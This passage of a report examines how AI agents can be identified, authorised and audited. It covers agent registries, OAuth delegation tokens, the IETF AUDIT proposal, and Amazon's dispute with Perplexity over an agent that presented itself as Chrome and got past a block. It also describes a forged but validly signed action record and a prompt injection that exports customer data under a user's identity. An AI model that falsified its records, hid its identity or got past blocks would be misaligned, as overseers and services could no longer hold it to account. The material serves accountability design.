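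A monitoring stage would help, because companies are likely to forget some of their agents. Dickson and colleagues expect that an organisation with dozens of approved agents today may have hundreds within 18 months. They warn that outdated records create gaps that are hard to notice, and that overly broad permissions defeat the control. Many SPF records are already too broad in this way.

Dickson and colleagues find the email precedent reassuring because DNS-based checks have worked at internet scale for over a decade. However, DMARC spread slowly while it was voluntary.

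### The sellers' interest

Companies that sell domain names or certificates contributed to all three proposals. Bladel's slides, whose audience works in the domain name business, compare the forecast of a billion agents with the roughly 350 million domain names registered today. Under ANS, an operator doesn't need to buy a new domain for every agent, because it can create names under one it already owns. DNSid allows this too, but Ihsanullah writes that its benefits are strongest when each agent has a separately registered domain, which would mean more sales for companies like Identity Digital. Certificate authorities also sell certificates that involve extra checks on the organisation, and an agent's identity score in ANS rises if its operator obtains one.

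These interests don't make the designs wrong, and registrars and certificate authorities have long experience checking who controls a domain. But the incentives differ from those behind Certificate Transparency, which a browser maker imposed on certificate sellers. With agents, the sellers are proposing checks that would bring them business, while websites that refused unregistered agents would bear most of the burden of doing so.

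### Who would refuse an unlogged agent?

ANS has no equivalent of Chrome, which pushed certificate authorities to log their certificates by refusing unlogged ones. The ANS site states that "Applications still decide what a peer may do." Each service has to add the checks, install the private authority's root certificate and turn away honest customers whose agents have not registered. As long as registrations number in the thousands, a service open to the public has little reason to do this.

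A few intermediaries could decide for many services at once whether to refuse unregistered agents. The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service, which helps agents find one another, already supports verification of ANS identities. A directory could leave out unregistered agents, but this wouldn't stop an agent that already had the hotel's address. Cloudflare is better placed because it already decides how to treat bots on behalf of many sites. In the Linux Foundation's June announcement, Cloudflare's chief technology officer promised to support ANS but said nothing about refusing unregistered agents. DigiCert's gateway is designed to refuse them, but it protects only the companies that install it.

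Even a service that required the Gold check would depend on the log operator's honesty. One company may run both the registration authority and the log, and Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that it could then forge a registration with no independent check. Their main safeguard is to publish the log's root hash on a separate distributed ledger, which would expose changes to old entries but wouldn't prevent false new ones. Unlike Chrome's policy for web certificates, the draft doesn't require a second log operator.

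### China divides the link between two agencies

In China's national system, no business learns who is behind an agent, but the state can find out. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe how the system works in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. Three of the four authors work for state bodies involved in the system. The fourth, Yifan He, leads a company that helped develop it and has a commercial interest in the joint venture that runs it. They disclose these interests and concede that outsiders cannot reproduce the system.

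A traveller who wants to link a booking agent first uses a face scan to prove their identity to a service of the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry sends a confirmation and a reference number to the State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under China's economic planning agency. Each organisation that uses the service receives a different number for the same person, so SIC cannot use its number to find the traveller in other organisations' records.

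SIC connects the number to the agent's public key and issues the agent a credential. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which administers the .cn domain, gives the agent a public name that looks like an email address. The traveller verifies their identity once but has to link each separately installed agent.

When the agent books a room, its software generates a fresh proof from the credential. The hotel can confirm that a verified person is behind the agent, and it keeps the proof as evidence. The table shows how the information is divided.

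| Party | What it knows | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Which person each reference number belongs to | Which agents that person has |
| SIC | Which agents are linked to each reference number | Who the person is |
| CNNIC | The agent's public name, key and current internet location | The reference number and the person |
| Hotel | The agent's public name and what it requested | The reference number and the person |

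To trace the agent, a judicial or law-enforcement authority orders SIC to hand over the reference number, then orders the ministry to name the person. The hotel cannot do this itself. Law and policy limit such orders, but no technical barrier would stop an improper one. The system also doesn't notify the person. Each agency may log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs to review a complete trace. The separation between SIC and the ministry may also be weaker when the police investigate, because the ministry oversees the police.

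The ministry's identity service operates under regulations in force since July 2025. According to He and colleagues, a platform that verifies someone through the service is not allowed to demand the person's plaintext identity. Specifically authorised government agencies can still obtain it. For company-owned agents, the state's register of organisations takes the ministry's place.

He and colleagues wrote before the public launch, due in the third quarter of 2026. They report that the system worked in internal tests, but give no figures for linked agents or completed traces. They plan to publish these figures where the government permits, and commit to not treating a low number of traces as proof of success. At the time, Chinese law did not require operators to link their agents. But services can refuse agents without the credential, and the pressure on operators to link would grow as more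 services did so.

A trace may also fail to identify who was responsible. Sub-agents that run through the same connecting software share their parent's key, so the evidence points to the group and not to the one that acted. A fraudster could also pay a stranger to pass the face scan once, then link any number of agents to that stranger. Because earlier real-name systems produced black markets in verified identities, He and colleagues expect one here too.

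### Does accountability require a disclosed identity?

Companies that sell identity software for agents generally assume that disclosing who is behind an agent reduces harm. Okta, Ping Identity and other vendors cited by He and colleagues sell products that tie every agent to a known person or organisation. As He and colleagues point out, this material comes from the vendors. It is evidence of what they offer, not of whether disclosure reduces harm. The vendors' reasoning is sensible, though, because a hotel that knows who is behind an agent can ban that person, reward reliable customers and pursue a claim without asking the police for help.

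He and colleagues reply that a victim ultimately needs somebody who is legally responsible, and that a sealed link can provide this just as well as a public one. The argument is strongest for serious fraud and weaker for a case like the Lisbon booking, which went €340 over the traveller's limit, because the authorities are unlikely to trace an agent for that sum. He and colleagues accept that victims cannot identify the responsible person themselves, and that bans work less well because a banned person can return with a new agent. SIC can block all of a person's agents at the request of authorised government agencies, but He and colleagues have not established which agencies qualify or whether the person can appeal.

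Privacy critics worry about linked records as well as disclosed names. Flanagan warns that the information that services exchange to establish trust in an agent could also identify its user. The designs give grounds for this concern, because an agent keeps the same domain in ANS, and the same public name in the Chinese system, with every service it uses. As He and colleagues acknowledge, services could pool their records into a profile of the agent, and an agent that books one household's appointments reveals whose it is. Nobody has yet measured how often services pool records in this way.

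The risk is greatest for people who run agents under their own domains, because nobody else uses those names. Customers of a large operator can share its domain, which makes them harder for websites to tell apart, although the operator still knows who they are. Ihsanullah suggests giving each agent a separate domain with a meaningless name, but this protects only people willing to pay for and manage several domains. In China, SIC can see all of one person's agents together, and a single order to the ministry would reveal that person's name.

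He and colleagues do not dispute the objection about state access, and write that Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both agencies. Dividing the data protects people against a thief or a dishonest employee at one agency, but not against a government that controls both. They concede that a cryptographic scheme would resist abuse better if every trace required several parties to cooperate, but they expect the state would appoint those parties too. They decline to judge whether Chinese courts would restrain improper traces, but cite evidence that other surveillance powers have tended to spread from serious crimes to lesser matters.

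Tracing is even harder when an agent acts across a border. If an agent linked in China had booked the room in Lisbon, the hotel would depend on Chinese authorities to order the trace. He and colleagues report that no countries have agreed to recognise one another's agent identities. They predict that countries with strong legal protections will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, and that commerce between agents will split between the same two groups of countries. Domain names work in every country, but Ihsanullah notes that finding the person behind one may also require legal process.

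## Records of what an agent did and who authorised it

The Lisbon hotel can use a registry to find the company behind the sub-agent, but not to learn what the traveller allowed or where the €600 limit disappeared. Several companies hold parts of that information, so an investigator has to connect their records. Some of the necessary standards already exist. OAuth, the system that lets an app read your calendar without your password, can identify both a user and an agent in the same token. Other standards identify the running software. No finished standard connects these to the companies' logs, and surveys suggest that many companies don't use the existing standards for their agents.

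### The Lisbon booking, hop by hop

Suppose one company runs the assistant at assistant.example and another runs the sub-agent at travel-assistant.example. The sub-agent books through the hotel's reservation service, a tool run by a third company. Each agent needs its own identity and proof of whom it is acting for.

SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software, can supply the identity. When the sub-agent's process starts, a server at the travel company checks facts such as which machine and container it is running in. The server then issues a short-lived credential with an ID such as spiffe://travel-assistant.example/booking, so the process doesn't need a permanent password that somebody could copy from a settings file. Operators often give every copy of a service the same ID, so identifying one agent instance requires an additional number. An IETF working group called WIMSE (Workload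 Identity in Multi System Environments) is writing standards for using such identities across several systems and companies.

OAuth can supply the link to the traveller. Its token exchange extension, published in January 2020, allows a token to contain two identities. The "sub" field identifies the subject, here the traveller, and the "act" field identifies the actor, here an agent.

1. The traveller logs in and allows the assistant to book a hotel. An authorisation server, which issues OAuth tokens, gives the assistant a token that identifies them both.
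2. The assistant writes instructions for the sub-agent and passes on the token.
3. The sub-agent presents this token and its own credential to the authorisation server, which issues a narrower token for use at the hotel.
4. The sub-agent sends the booking with the new token. The hotel checks the server's signature, the expiry time and the permissions.

The token in the last step might look like this:

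```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "sub": "traveller-7f3",
  "aud": "https://hotel.example",
  "exp": 1796465100,
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "hotel_booking",
    "max_price": "600.00 EUR",
    "refundable": true
  }],
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://travel-assistant.example/booking",
    "act": { "sub": "spiffe://assistant.example/concierge" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" field identifies the sub-agent, and the inner one identifies the assistant. Each further exchange adds a layer, so the token records the delegation chain. The token includes the traveller's conditions, so the hotel could refuse a €940 booking for breaking them. Distrust of the assistant should not be a reason to refuse, because under the token exchange standard access decisions depend on the subject and the current actor, and earlier actors are listed for information only. The hotel also has to trust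 login.example, which it may never have dealt with.

Even with this token, each party's log holds only part of the history.

| Party | What its log could hold | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's operator | The traveller's words, and the instructions it gave the sub-agent | What the hotel's site showed the sub-agent |
| Authorisation server | Which tokens it issued, to whom and with what limits | What the agents did with them |
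| Sub-agent's operator | The instructions it received, the pages it read and the order it sent | The traveller's original words |
| Hotel | The order, the token, and the price and terms it applied | Why the agent chose that room |

If the assistant left out "refundable", comparing the first and third logs would show the omission. If the hotel raised the price at the last step, comparing the third and fourth would show the increase.

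### Where the chain breaks

If the agents share an API key, there is no token. The hotel's log shows that somebody used the travel company's key, but it does not identify a subject or actor, and any of the company's agents could have sent the order.

An agent that borrows its user's credentials leaves a more misleading record. In *Your Agent Is Impersonating You*, Darinor (2026) describes an agent that uses an employee's OAuth token to reach a customer database. If a web page tricks the agent into exporting the customer list, the logs show the employee running a legitimate export, with no sign that software did it. Putting the agent in the "act" field would solve this, but Darinor writes that most agent systems still impersonate their users. The stored card in the Lisbon booking has the same weakness.

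A chain can also start correctly and break partway. The hotel's reservation service may pass bookings to an older system that accepts only an API key. That system never receives the token, so its log attributes every booking to the reservation service. Sweeney, an engineer who replied to a proposal for auditing agents, asked for guidance on this case, where one or more hops use cookies, API keys or custom session tokens instead of OAuth. Email has a similar gap when a mailing list rewrites the From line, because the recipient's server can then verify the list's domain but not the author's.

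Even complete logs may share no identifier. The assistant's operator might file the job under a conversation number, the travel company under a task number and the hotel under a reservation number. Matching the logs by time is difficult if a booking agent sends several orders to the same hotel in a minute.

Even a small chance of a missing record at each hop makes a complete record unlikely when the chain is long. If each hop leaves a usable record with probability r, independently of the others, a chain of n hops has a complete record with probability rⁿ.

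| Chance that each hop leaves a record | Complete chain, 2 hops | Complete chain, 5 hops | Complete chain, 10 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

If each hop has a 90% chance of having a record, independently of the others, only 59% of five-hop chains are complete. An investigator who works back from the hotel until the first missing record gets through 3.7 hops on average. Real gaps are unlikely to be independent, because one careless operator may run several hops. If the gaps always fell in the same chains, 90% of chains would be complete, and if no two gaps fell in the same chain, only 50% would be. A common identifier helps in every case because the investigator can skip a missing record and find the ones on either side.

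### An architecture for auditing agents

The most detailed proposal for joining these records is *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), by Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute. It describes a case much like the Lisbon booking. A user asks for a cheap flight, the request passes through agents at a booking agency and an airline, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket they can't cancel. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents was at fault, or whom to ask for a refund.

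The proposal has four types of record.

| Record | What it captures | Example from the Lisbon booking |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, replies, approvals and refusals | The traveller's request for a refundable room for up to €600 |
| Delegation | Authority that one party gives another, and its limits | The assistant allows the sub-agent to book one hotel |
| Authorisation transition | A change in what an agent may do | The traveller approves a higher price, or withdraws permission |
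| Action | What an agent did, at the point where it took effect | The order for a €940 room |

The authorisation records matter because permissions can change during a task. If the traveller approved a higher price at 10:02, an order for €940 was allowed at 10:03 but not at 10:01. An auditor can put these records in order to work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

Each record includes a trace identifier for the whole task and a reference to the event that led to it. The companies pass these identifiers with their requests, for example in HTTP headers or inside the OAuth token. The hotel would record the order as it arrived, without relying on the sub-agent's account of it. No central system has to monitor the whole task, because an auditor can assemble the records afterwards. The architecture is meant for investigation, and Kühlewind and Birkholz do not cover its possible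 use for stopping an agent while it works.

Two optional safeguards make the records harder to dispute. One is attestation, which is evidence of where a record came from. The weakest form is the agent's own signature. In the strongest form, the computer that produced the record also supplies evidence of what software it was running and how it was configured, and a separate verifier compares this evidence with approved values. This goes further than the Agent Name Service, which records only the version that an operator declares.

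The other safeguard is a transparency log, based on an IETF design called SCITT. Someone submits a signed record, or a hash of it, and the log returns a receipt that proves the record is in the log. After that, nobody can plausibly deny that the record existed or replace it with a different version. The receipt shows that the record existed when it was registered, and an attestation helps an auditor judge whether the record is authentic.

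Each party sends its records to an audit store, which can be anything from an append-only database to a public registry. The store should be separate from the agent, because an operator that keeps the only record of its agent can't prove much to anyone else. Kühlewind and Birkholz also allow a simpler arrangement, where each agent has its own store and sends copies of its records to the agents it deals with. The hotel and the travel company would then hold copies of each other's records. Neither could rewrite its own records without contradicting the other's copy, but no independent party would hold a copy.

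The design is still unsettled on some important points. In one passage, an auditing system may use attestations, a transparency log, both or neither, but in another, accountability requires an independent auditing service. The human user is the subject in the text, but the sample token puts the agent in the subject field and has no "act" field. The samples are only illustrations, but developers who copied this one would have trouble matching it with ordinary OAuth records.

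### A false record with a valid signature

Suppose the travel company wants to hide its sub-agent's mistake. It could submit this record, adapted from a sample by Kühlewind and Birkholz, with invented fields for the price and terms:

```
{
  "type": "action",
  "trace_id": "trace-lisbon-31",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-05T10:00:00Z",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "booking-204" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "traveller-7f3" },
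  "action": {
    "target": "hotel.example",
    "operation": "create_booking",
    "price": "590.00 EUR",
    "refundable": true
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["traveller-7f3", "assistant-88", "booking-204"]
}
```

The company signs the record with its real key, and the log issues a genuine receipt. Every cryptographic check succeeds, even though the sub-agent actually ordered a non-refundable room for €940. The receipt proves only that the company made this claim and can't withdraw it. Even an attestation from the computer might not help, because approved recording software will store false information that another program gives it.

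The hotel's record can expose the lie because it shows the order as the hotel received it. An auditor who has both records knows that at least one is false, though not necessarily which. The sub-agent's request could show which if its signature covered the body of the order, because the hotel would then have the travel company's own signature on a booking for €940. The minimal signature that Web Bot Auth requires would not give the hotel this proof.

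A dishonest operator could also leave out a damaging record, or write one after the dispute begins and backdate it. The receipt makes backdating risky. If the company registered the record three weeks after the booking, the gap would be hard to explain. An omission is harder to detect, unless another company's record refers to the missing event.

Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that the architecture can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators in every role who cooperate to deceive the auditor. They suggest registering records with several transparency logs and checking that the logs agree, to guard against a single corrupt log. Chrome requires certificates to be recorded in several logs partly for the same reason.

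### The AUDIT proposal at the IETF

In May 2026 Kühlewind and Birkholz proposed a new IETF working group called AUDIT, short for Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability. Under the draft charter, which Birkholz circulated on 20 May (Birkholz, 2026, *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*), the group would produce an architecture, standard record formats, extensions to protocols such as OAuth and HTTP, and advice for operators. The charter excluded auditing policies and compliance frameworks, so the group would define what a record looks like, but not which actions an operator must record or how long it must keep the records.

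Thomas Fossati, another IETF participant, saw "quite a lot of overlap" with at least four existing groups and advised Kühlewind and Birkholz to consult them. Kühlewind (2026) made the formal request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, on 22 May, with Pam Dingle of Microsoft as a third sponsor. It listed six overlapping groups, including OAuth, WIMSE and Web Bot Auth, and gave an expected attendance of about 100 for a session. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and the request's history gives no reason. Overlap is a plausible reason, but the IETF also declines requests that it considers premature.

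The proposal returned in the autumn, when AUDIT got a session at the IETF's San Francisco meeting, which the IETF lists as running from 14 to 20 November. It was a "Birds of a Feather" session, which the IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* describes as an initial discussion of a topic. The IETF agenda set aside 90 minutes, a third of it for open discussion of the scope and charter. It also barred presentations of draft solutions so that participants could focus on whether and how to take up the problem. Three speakers were due to present use cases for consumers, for companies setting up cloud services, and for auditing audio and text.

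Flanagan confirms that the session took place, but its outcome is unclear. The architecture is still an individual draft, which means no IETF working group has adopted it.

AUDIT also has to fit with several other efforts to standardise what agents may do. In September, the OAuth working group held a series of online meetings on whether its long-standing assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement (Flanagan, 2026, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*). Two independent proposals for authorising agents are both called AAuth. One, by Dick Hardt, is now under discussion at the OpenID Foundation, and the other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. The WIMSE group has a third proposal, the AI Identity Management System. Flanagan wrote a guide to these proposals, *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (2026), partly to sort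 them out for herself. If different operators adopt different proposals, a chain that crosses between them could break even though every operator follows a standard.

### What companies do now

Otsuka and colleagues cite survey results showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right and that 45.6% use shared API keys. Sources disagree about where these figures come from. *45.6% of AI Agents Share Credentials*, by The Nexus Guard, credits both to a report by AGAT Software and describes a survey of over 900 executives and practitioners. VentureBeat, a technology news site, credits the 45.6% to Gravitee, as well as a finding that 25.5% of deployed agents can create and instruct other agents. The Nexus Guard also lists the 25.5% figure, so both accounts almost certainly describe the same survey.

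Gravitee is the more likely source. Gravitee (2026) announced its own research in a report called *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, and AGAT may have repeated the results. Gravitee sells software for managing agents, so it benefits if companies worry about them.

The 45.6% refers to technical teams that rely on shared keys when one agent authenticates to another, not to organisations that use shared keys for everything their agents do. Agent-to-agent authentication is the most relevant case for a delegation chain, because a shared key hides the agent's identity at the point where one agent hands a task to the next. In the same survey, only 24.4% of organisations had full visibility into which of their agents communicate with each other.

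Other surveys report similar findings. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes agents that often borrow human or shared identities. The group reports that more than two-thirds of organisations can't clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's, 52% use workload identities for agents, and 43% rely on shared service accounts. In another of its surveys, carried out with the identity company Strata, 44% of respondents used or planned to use permanent API keys for agents, and 43% usernames and passwords. Only 21% kept a real-time registry of their agents.

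The 52% with workload identities can be consistent with the 21.9% that treat agents as separate identities, because a company can give one workload identity to a server that runs many agents, or use workload identities for some agents and shared accounts for others. Even a company with one well-identified agent and a thousand on a shared key could truthfully say that it uses workload identities. None of these surveys measures coverage, meaning the share of agents' actions that carry a checkable identity.

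### European logging duties and American standards work

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Both the provider and the company using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months should outlast many card disputes and is far longer than the 72 hours for which one cloud service kept its records in 2024.

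These duties would probably not cover the Lisbon booking, because arranging a hotel room is not one of the Act's high-risk uses. They also don't require companies to use a common trace identifier, so two operators could both comply and still be unable to match their logs.

The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. Operators therefore need to check the amended timetable before relying on the original date.

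In the United States, NIST has so far worked through voluntary standards. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, and invited comments until 2 April. The paper discusses how businesses could apply existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, and connect an agent's actions to the authority behind them. NIST also started a wider initiative on agent standards that month. The concept paper only proposes a project and imposes no duties, but NIST's advice can be influential when government agencies adopt it. For example, the federal DMARC deadlines followed the sequence NIST had recommended.

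### Why action logs can't be public

Publishing a website's certificate reveals little that was secret, apart from the occasional internal name, because the site already shows the certificate to every visitor. But a record of an agent's work can contain the user's instructions, the contents of private documents and the agent's reasoning. Someone reading the Lisbon log, for example, could learn when the traveller's home will be empty.

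Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that even with the contents removed, the identifiers can show how large a task was, which agents took part and in what order. Companies already use such traces of their own systems for planning, and attackers use them to learn how a system works. An identifier shared across many services also carries the same profiling risk as an agent's registered name.

Publishing agents' records would also catch fewer mistakes than publishing certificates does. Site owners know which certificates are genuine, but a stranger who saw a €940 booking in a public log would have no reason to think it was wrong. The people most able to spot the mistake already have the traveller's private instruction.

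The main alternatives protect different things.

| Arrangement | What the public sees | Can the operator change a record later? | Who can recognise a wrong booking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private log | Nothing | Yes, unless somebody else has a copy | The operator, if it looks |
| Private log with published hashes | That a record exists, and roughly when somebody registered it | Not without detection | Nobody outside until the operator discloses the record |
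| Disclosure to an investigator | Nothing | Yes, unless a hash or second copy exists | The investigator, by comparing it with the traveller's instruction |
| Public log | Everything | Not without detection | Anyone who also knows the instruction |

With published hashes, the operator keeps the record and registers only its hash. If there is a dispute, the operator hands over the record, and the investigator hashes it again. A match shows that nobody has changed the record since the operator registered the hash. Kühlewind and Birkholz want future formats to allow this for conversations.

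A plain hash can still reveal a short, predictable record. Suppose an outsider knows everything about the booking except its price, and that the price is a whole number of euros up to 2,000. The outsider can hash all 2,000 possibilities in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it, and keeping that number secret until an investigator needs it.

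The time of registration can also reveal that an interaction took place. An operator could combine a day's records in a Merkle tree, the structure that certificate logs use, and publish only the root. Outsiders would then learn almost nothing about individual bookings. But the operator could alter records until it published the root at the end of the day, which is long enough to notice a serious mistake and cover it up.

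Published hashes also don't force an operator to keep the records. If the travel company deletes the record of the €940 booking, the hash proves that something existed but can't restore it. Preventing this would require rules on how long to keep records and penalties for losing them. A contract with a payment network might be more practical than a court order for a dispute over €340.

Investigators don't need access to everything either. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting sensitive parts of a record for a particular auditor and, when a request leaves a company, replacing the earlier delegation chain with a reference that reveals nothing by itself. The hotel would receive only the reference, and the travel company would keep the information needed to match it to the chain. The hotel could then report the disputed booking without learning who else had taken part, but the investigator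 would depend on the travel company to supply the earlier chain.

For most disputes, the best compromise seems to be a private log whose hashes are published soon after each action and whose entries are disclosed on request. The traveller should also get a copy of the records that concern them, an idea close to the user's ledger that OpenAI suggested in 2023. An entry from the assistant that read "non-refundable, €940" could alert the traveller while the hotel might still agree to cancel.

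## Agents that do not identify themselves

Signatures, registries and logs would help the Lisbon hotel only if the sub-agent used them. An undeclared agent doesn't tell the service it visits that it is an agent or who operates it. It could make the same €940 booking while looking like a person using Chrome. The hotel would then have to work out from indirect evidence whether software had made the booking, and whose software it was.

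### Why an agent might stay undeclared

Some agents have no separate identity to declare. An agentic browser is an ordinary web browser with an AI model that can click and type for the user. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, an analysis by a former Mozilla employee, explains that such an agent must share the user's login details to buy things through the user's accounts. The shop receives requests from the same computer, home connection and account whether the person or the agent clicks.

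Other operators could declare their agents but expect worse treatment if they do. A website might refuse a declared agent, charge it for access or show it different content. Shops also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, since an agent can skip the sponsored products that sellers pay to display.

Criminals leave their agents unidentified to avoid being caught. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) points out that self-identification is voluntary, so malicious operators can avoid it, and even harmless ones may not do it consistently.

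### Amazon's demand that Comet identify itself

The best-documented dispute over undeclared agents concerns Comet, an agentic browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. Amazon's Conditions of Use require AI agents to identify themselves in its store. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer told Perplexity that Comet had broken this rule by presenting itself as Google Chrome (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*).

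According to Kaba, Amazon noticed Comet's agent in early August and asked Perplexity to identify it, but Perplexity refused. Amazon then blocked the agent (on 19 August, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got past the block.

Kaba argued that, to protect customers' data and restrict harmful behaviour, Amazon needs to know when an agent is present. Agents might also choose a worse price or delivery option than the customer would. Besides demanding that agents identify themselves, the letter told Perplexity to respect Amazon's decisions about agents in its shop, which could include refusing them.

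Amazon sued Perplexity in November. Perplexity called the legal threats "bullying" in a blog post quoted by Insurance Journal (2025). Its main defence is that Comet acts for the user, who is entitled to shop on Amazon and has chosen a tool to help. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts that Perplexity also accused Amazon of trying to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling.

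Comet's use of Chrome's name is weak evidence that Perplexity wanted to hide an agent. Educated Guesswork notes that other browsers built on Chrome's code, including Vivaldi and Brave, often send Chrome's user-agent string too, to avoid losing features on some sites. The quick update in August is stronger evidence, if Amazon's account is accurate, because Perplexity knew by then that Amazon objected.

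Educated Guesswork supports users' right to choose their software, and warns that a website could use Amazon's argument against a browser that blocks ads. The comparison has limits, because an ad blocker changes what the user sees, whereas a shopping agent can place an order that the shop has to fulfil or refund.

### Who accessed Amazon's computers?

Amazon first relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026, federal judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had kept doing so without authorisation after Amazon told it to stop. In her view, a customer's permission did not replace Amazon's. The appeals court put the injunction on hold while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

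On 4 August that court, the Ninth Circuit, cancelled the injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the result depended on how Comet works. The browser takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the browser to carry out. Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, the judges held that the user had "accessed" Amazon's computers with Perplexity's help. They also thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

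Amazon's lawyer argued that the agent stops working if someone cuts the connection to Perplexity, so the user cannot be acting alone. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's computer, and doubts that Amazon would object any less. It also points out that a company could send its own commands through a user's browser without any request from the user. The route a request takes is therefore not a reliable sign of who controlled it. With Comet, it is hard even to say who the operator is, because the user runs the browser while Perplexity runs the model that chooses each step.

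The ruling covers only whether Amazon was likely to win under the two hacking laws, and leaves open claims based on contract. The judges said the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy or one that contacts a website directly from its maker's servers. They did not decide whether an agent has to identify itself. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

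*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that turns to contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that its own servers contradicted. That could matter a great deal if the statement concerned how Comet communicates, since the ruling rests on those facts.

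The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant Muse, complaining that it did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. About three weeks later, Muse's requests began to carry Web Bot Auth signatures. The timing suggests that the block may have influenced Meta, but this is unconfirmed. Signing may not restore Muse's access to Amazon, because Amazon had asked Meta to remove it from Muse entirely, and a signed agent is easier to block. Muse also browses from cloud servers, so Meta may not be able to rely on the argument that protected Perplexity.

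### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025, while Amazon was trying to block Comet, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of crawling websites without identifying itself. Many sites publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages they want bots to avoid. According to *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), Cloudflare alleged that Perplexity bypassed these instructions by sending false user-agent strings to pass as ordinary users.

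Perplexity rejected this, arguing that fetching a page to answer a user's question differs from crawling the web to build a collection of pages. It also said that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from Browserbase's hosted browsers for Perplexity's own.

The first argument is the one Perplexity used against Amazon, and it doesn't explain why a fetcher that acts for a user should hide its name. The second is a dispute about attribution. Signatures would have helped only partly. A valid signature can prove that a request came from Perplexity, but an unsigned request could have come from anyone, including Perplexity.

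### What happens to agents that give their names

Operators have good reason to expect worse treatment if they declare their agents. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) tested this in October 2026 on 4,705 popular websites. The researchers' software requested the same pages under 15 identities and compared the results with those for an ordinary Chrome user-agent string. It also made extra requests as Chrome so that the researchers could allow for changes such as new headlines. The table shows some of the results.

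| Name the software gave | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered the page |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User, which fetches pages for users | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for users | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| GPTBot, which collects training data | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| ClaudeBot, which collects training data | 27.8% | 4.1% |

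A bot with an unknown name got into more sites than one that used a famous name. This makes sense if sites assume that a famous name is false unless the bot proves it. In this case the famous names were false, because the researchers were impersonating the companies' bots. To test this explanation, they used Anthropic's real fetcher to request 180 pages that their imitation of it had been refused. It retrieved 77% of them. The fetcher itself declined to retrieve another 14%, for reasons such as robots.txt, and websites blocked only 2%.

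Being able to prove a name therefore matters at least as much as giving it. Anthropic's fetcher could be recognised by its published internet addresses, which small operators may not have. Chen and colleagues argue that those operators could prove who they are by signing their requests. That is plausible, but the researchers tested only one company's fetcher and did not test signatures.

An operator that can't prove its identity has an incentive to hide it. In a smaller sample, 61% of the refusals that software received under AI names from a university network disappeared when the same software identified itself as Chrome. The remaining sites refused it under either name, apparently because it did not behave like a full browser. About 4% of all refusals under AI names were requests for payment, so some agents are asked to pay when they identify themselves.

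The website owner often may not have chosen the rule. Cloudflare and Akamai, another content delivery network, served 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. When fetchers that act for users were refused, 88% of the refusals came from sites whose robots.txt files did not disallow them. An honest operator could follow a site's published policy and still have its agent blocked.

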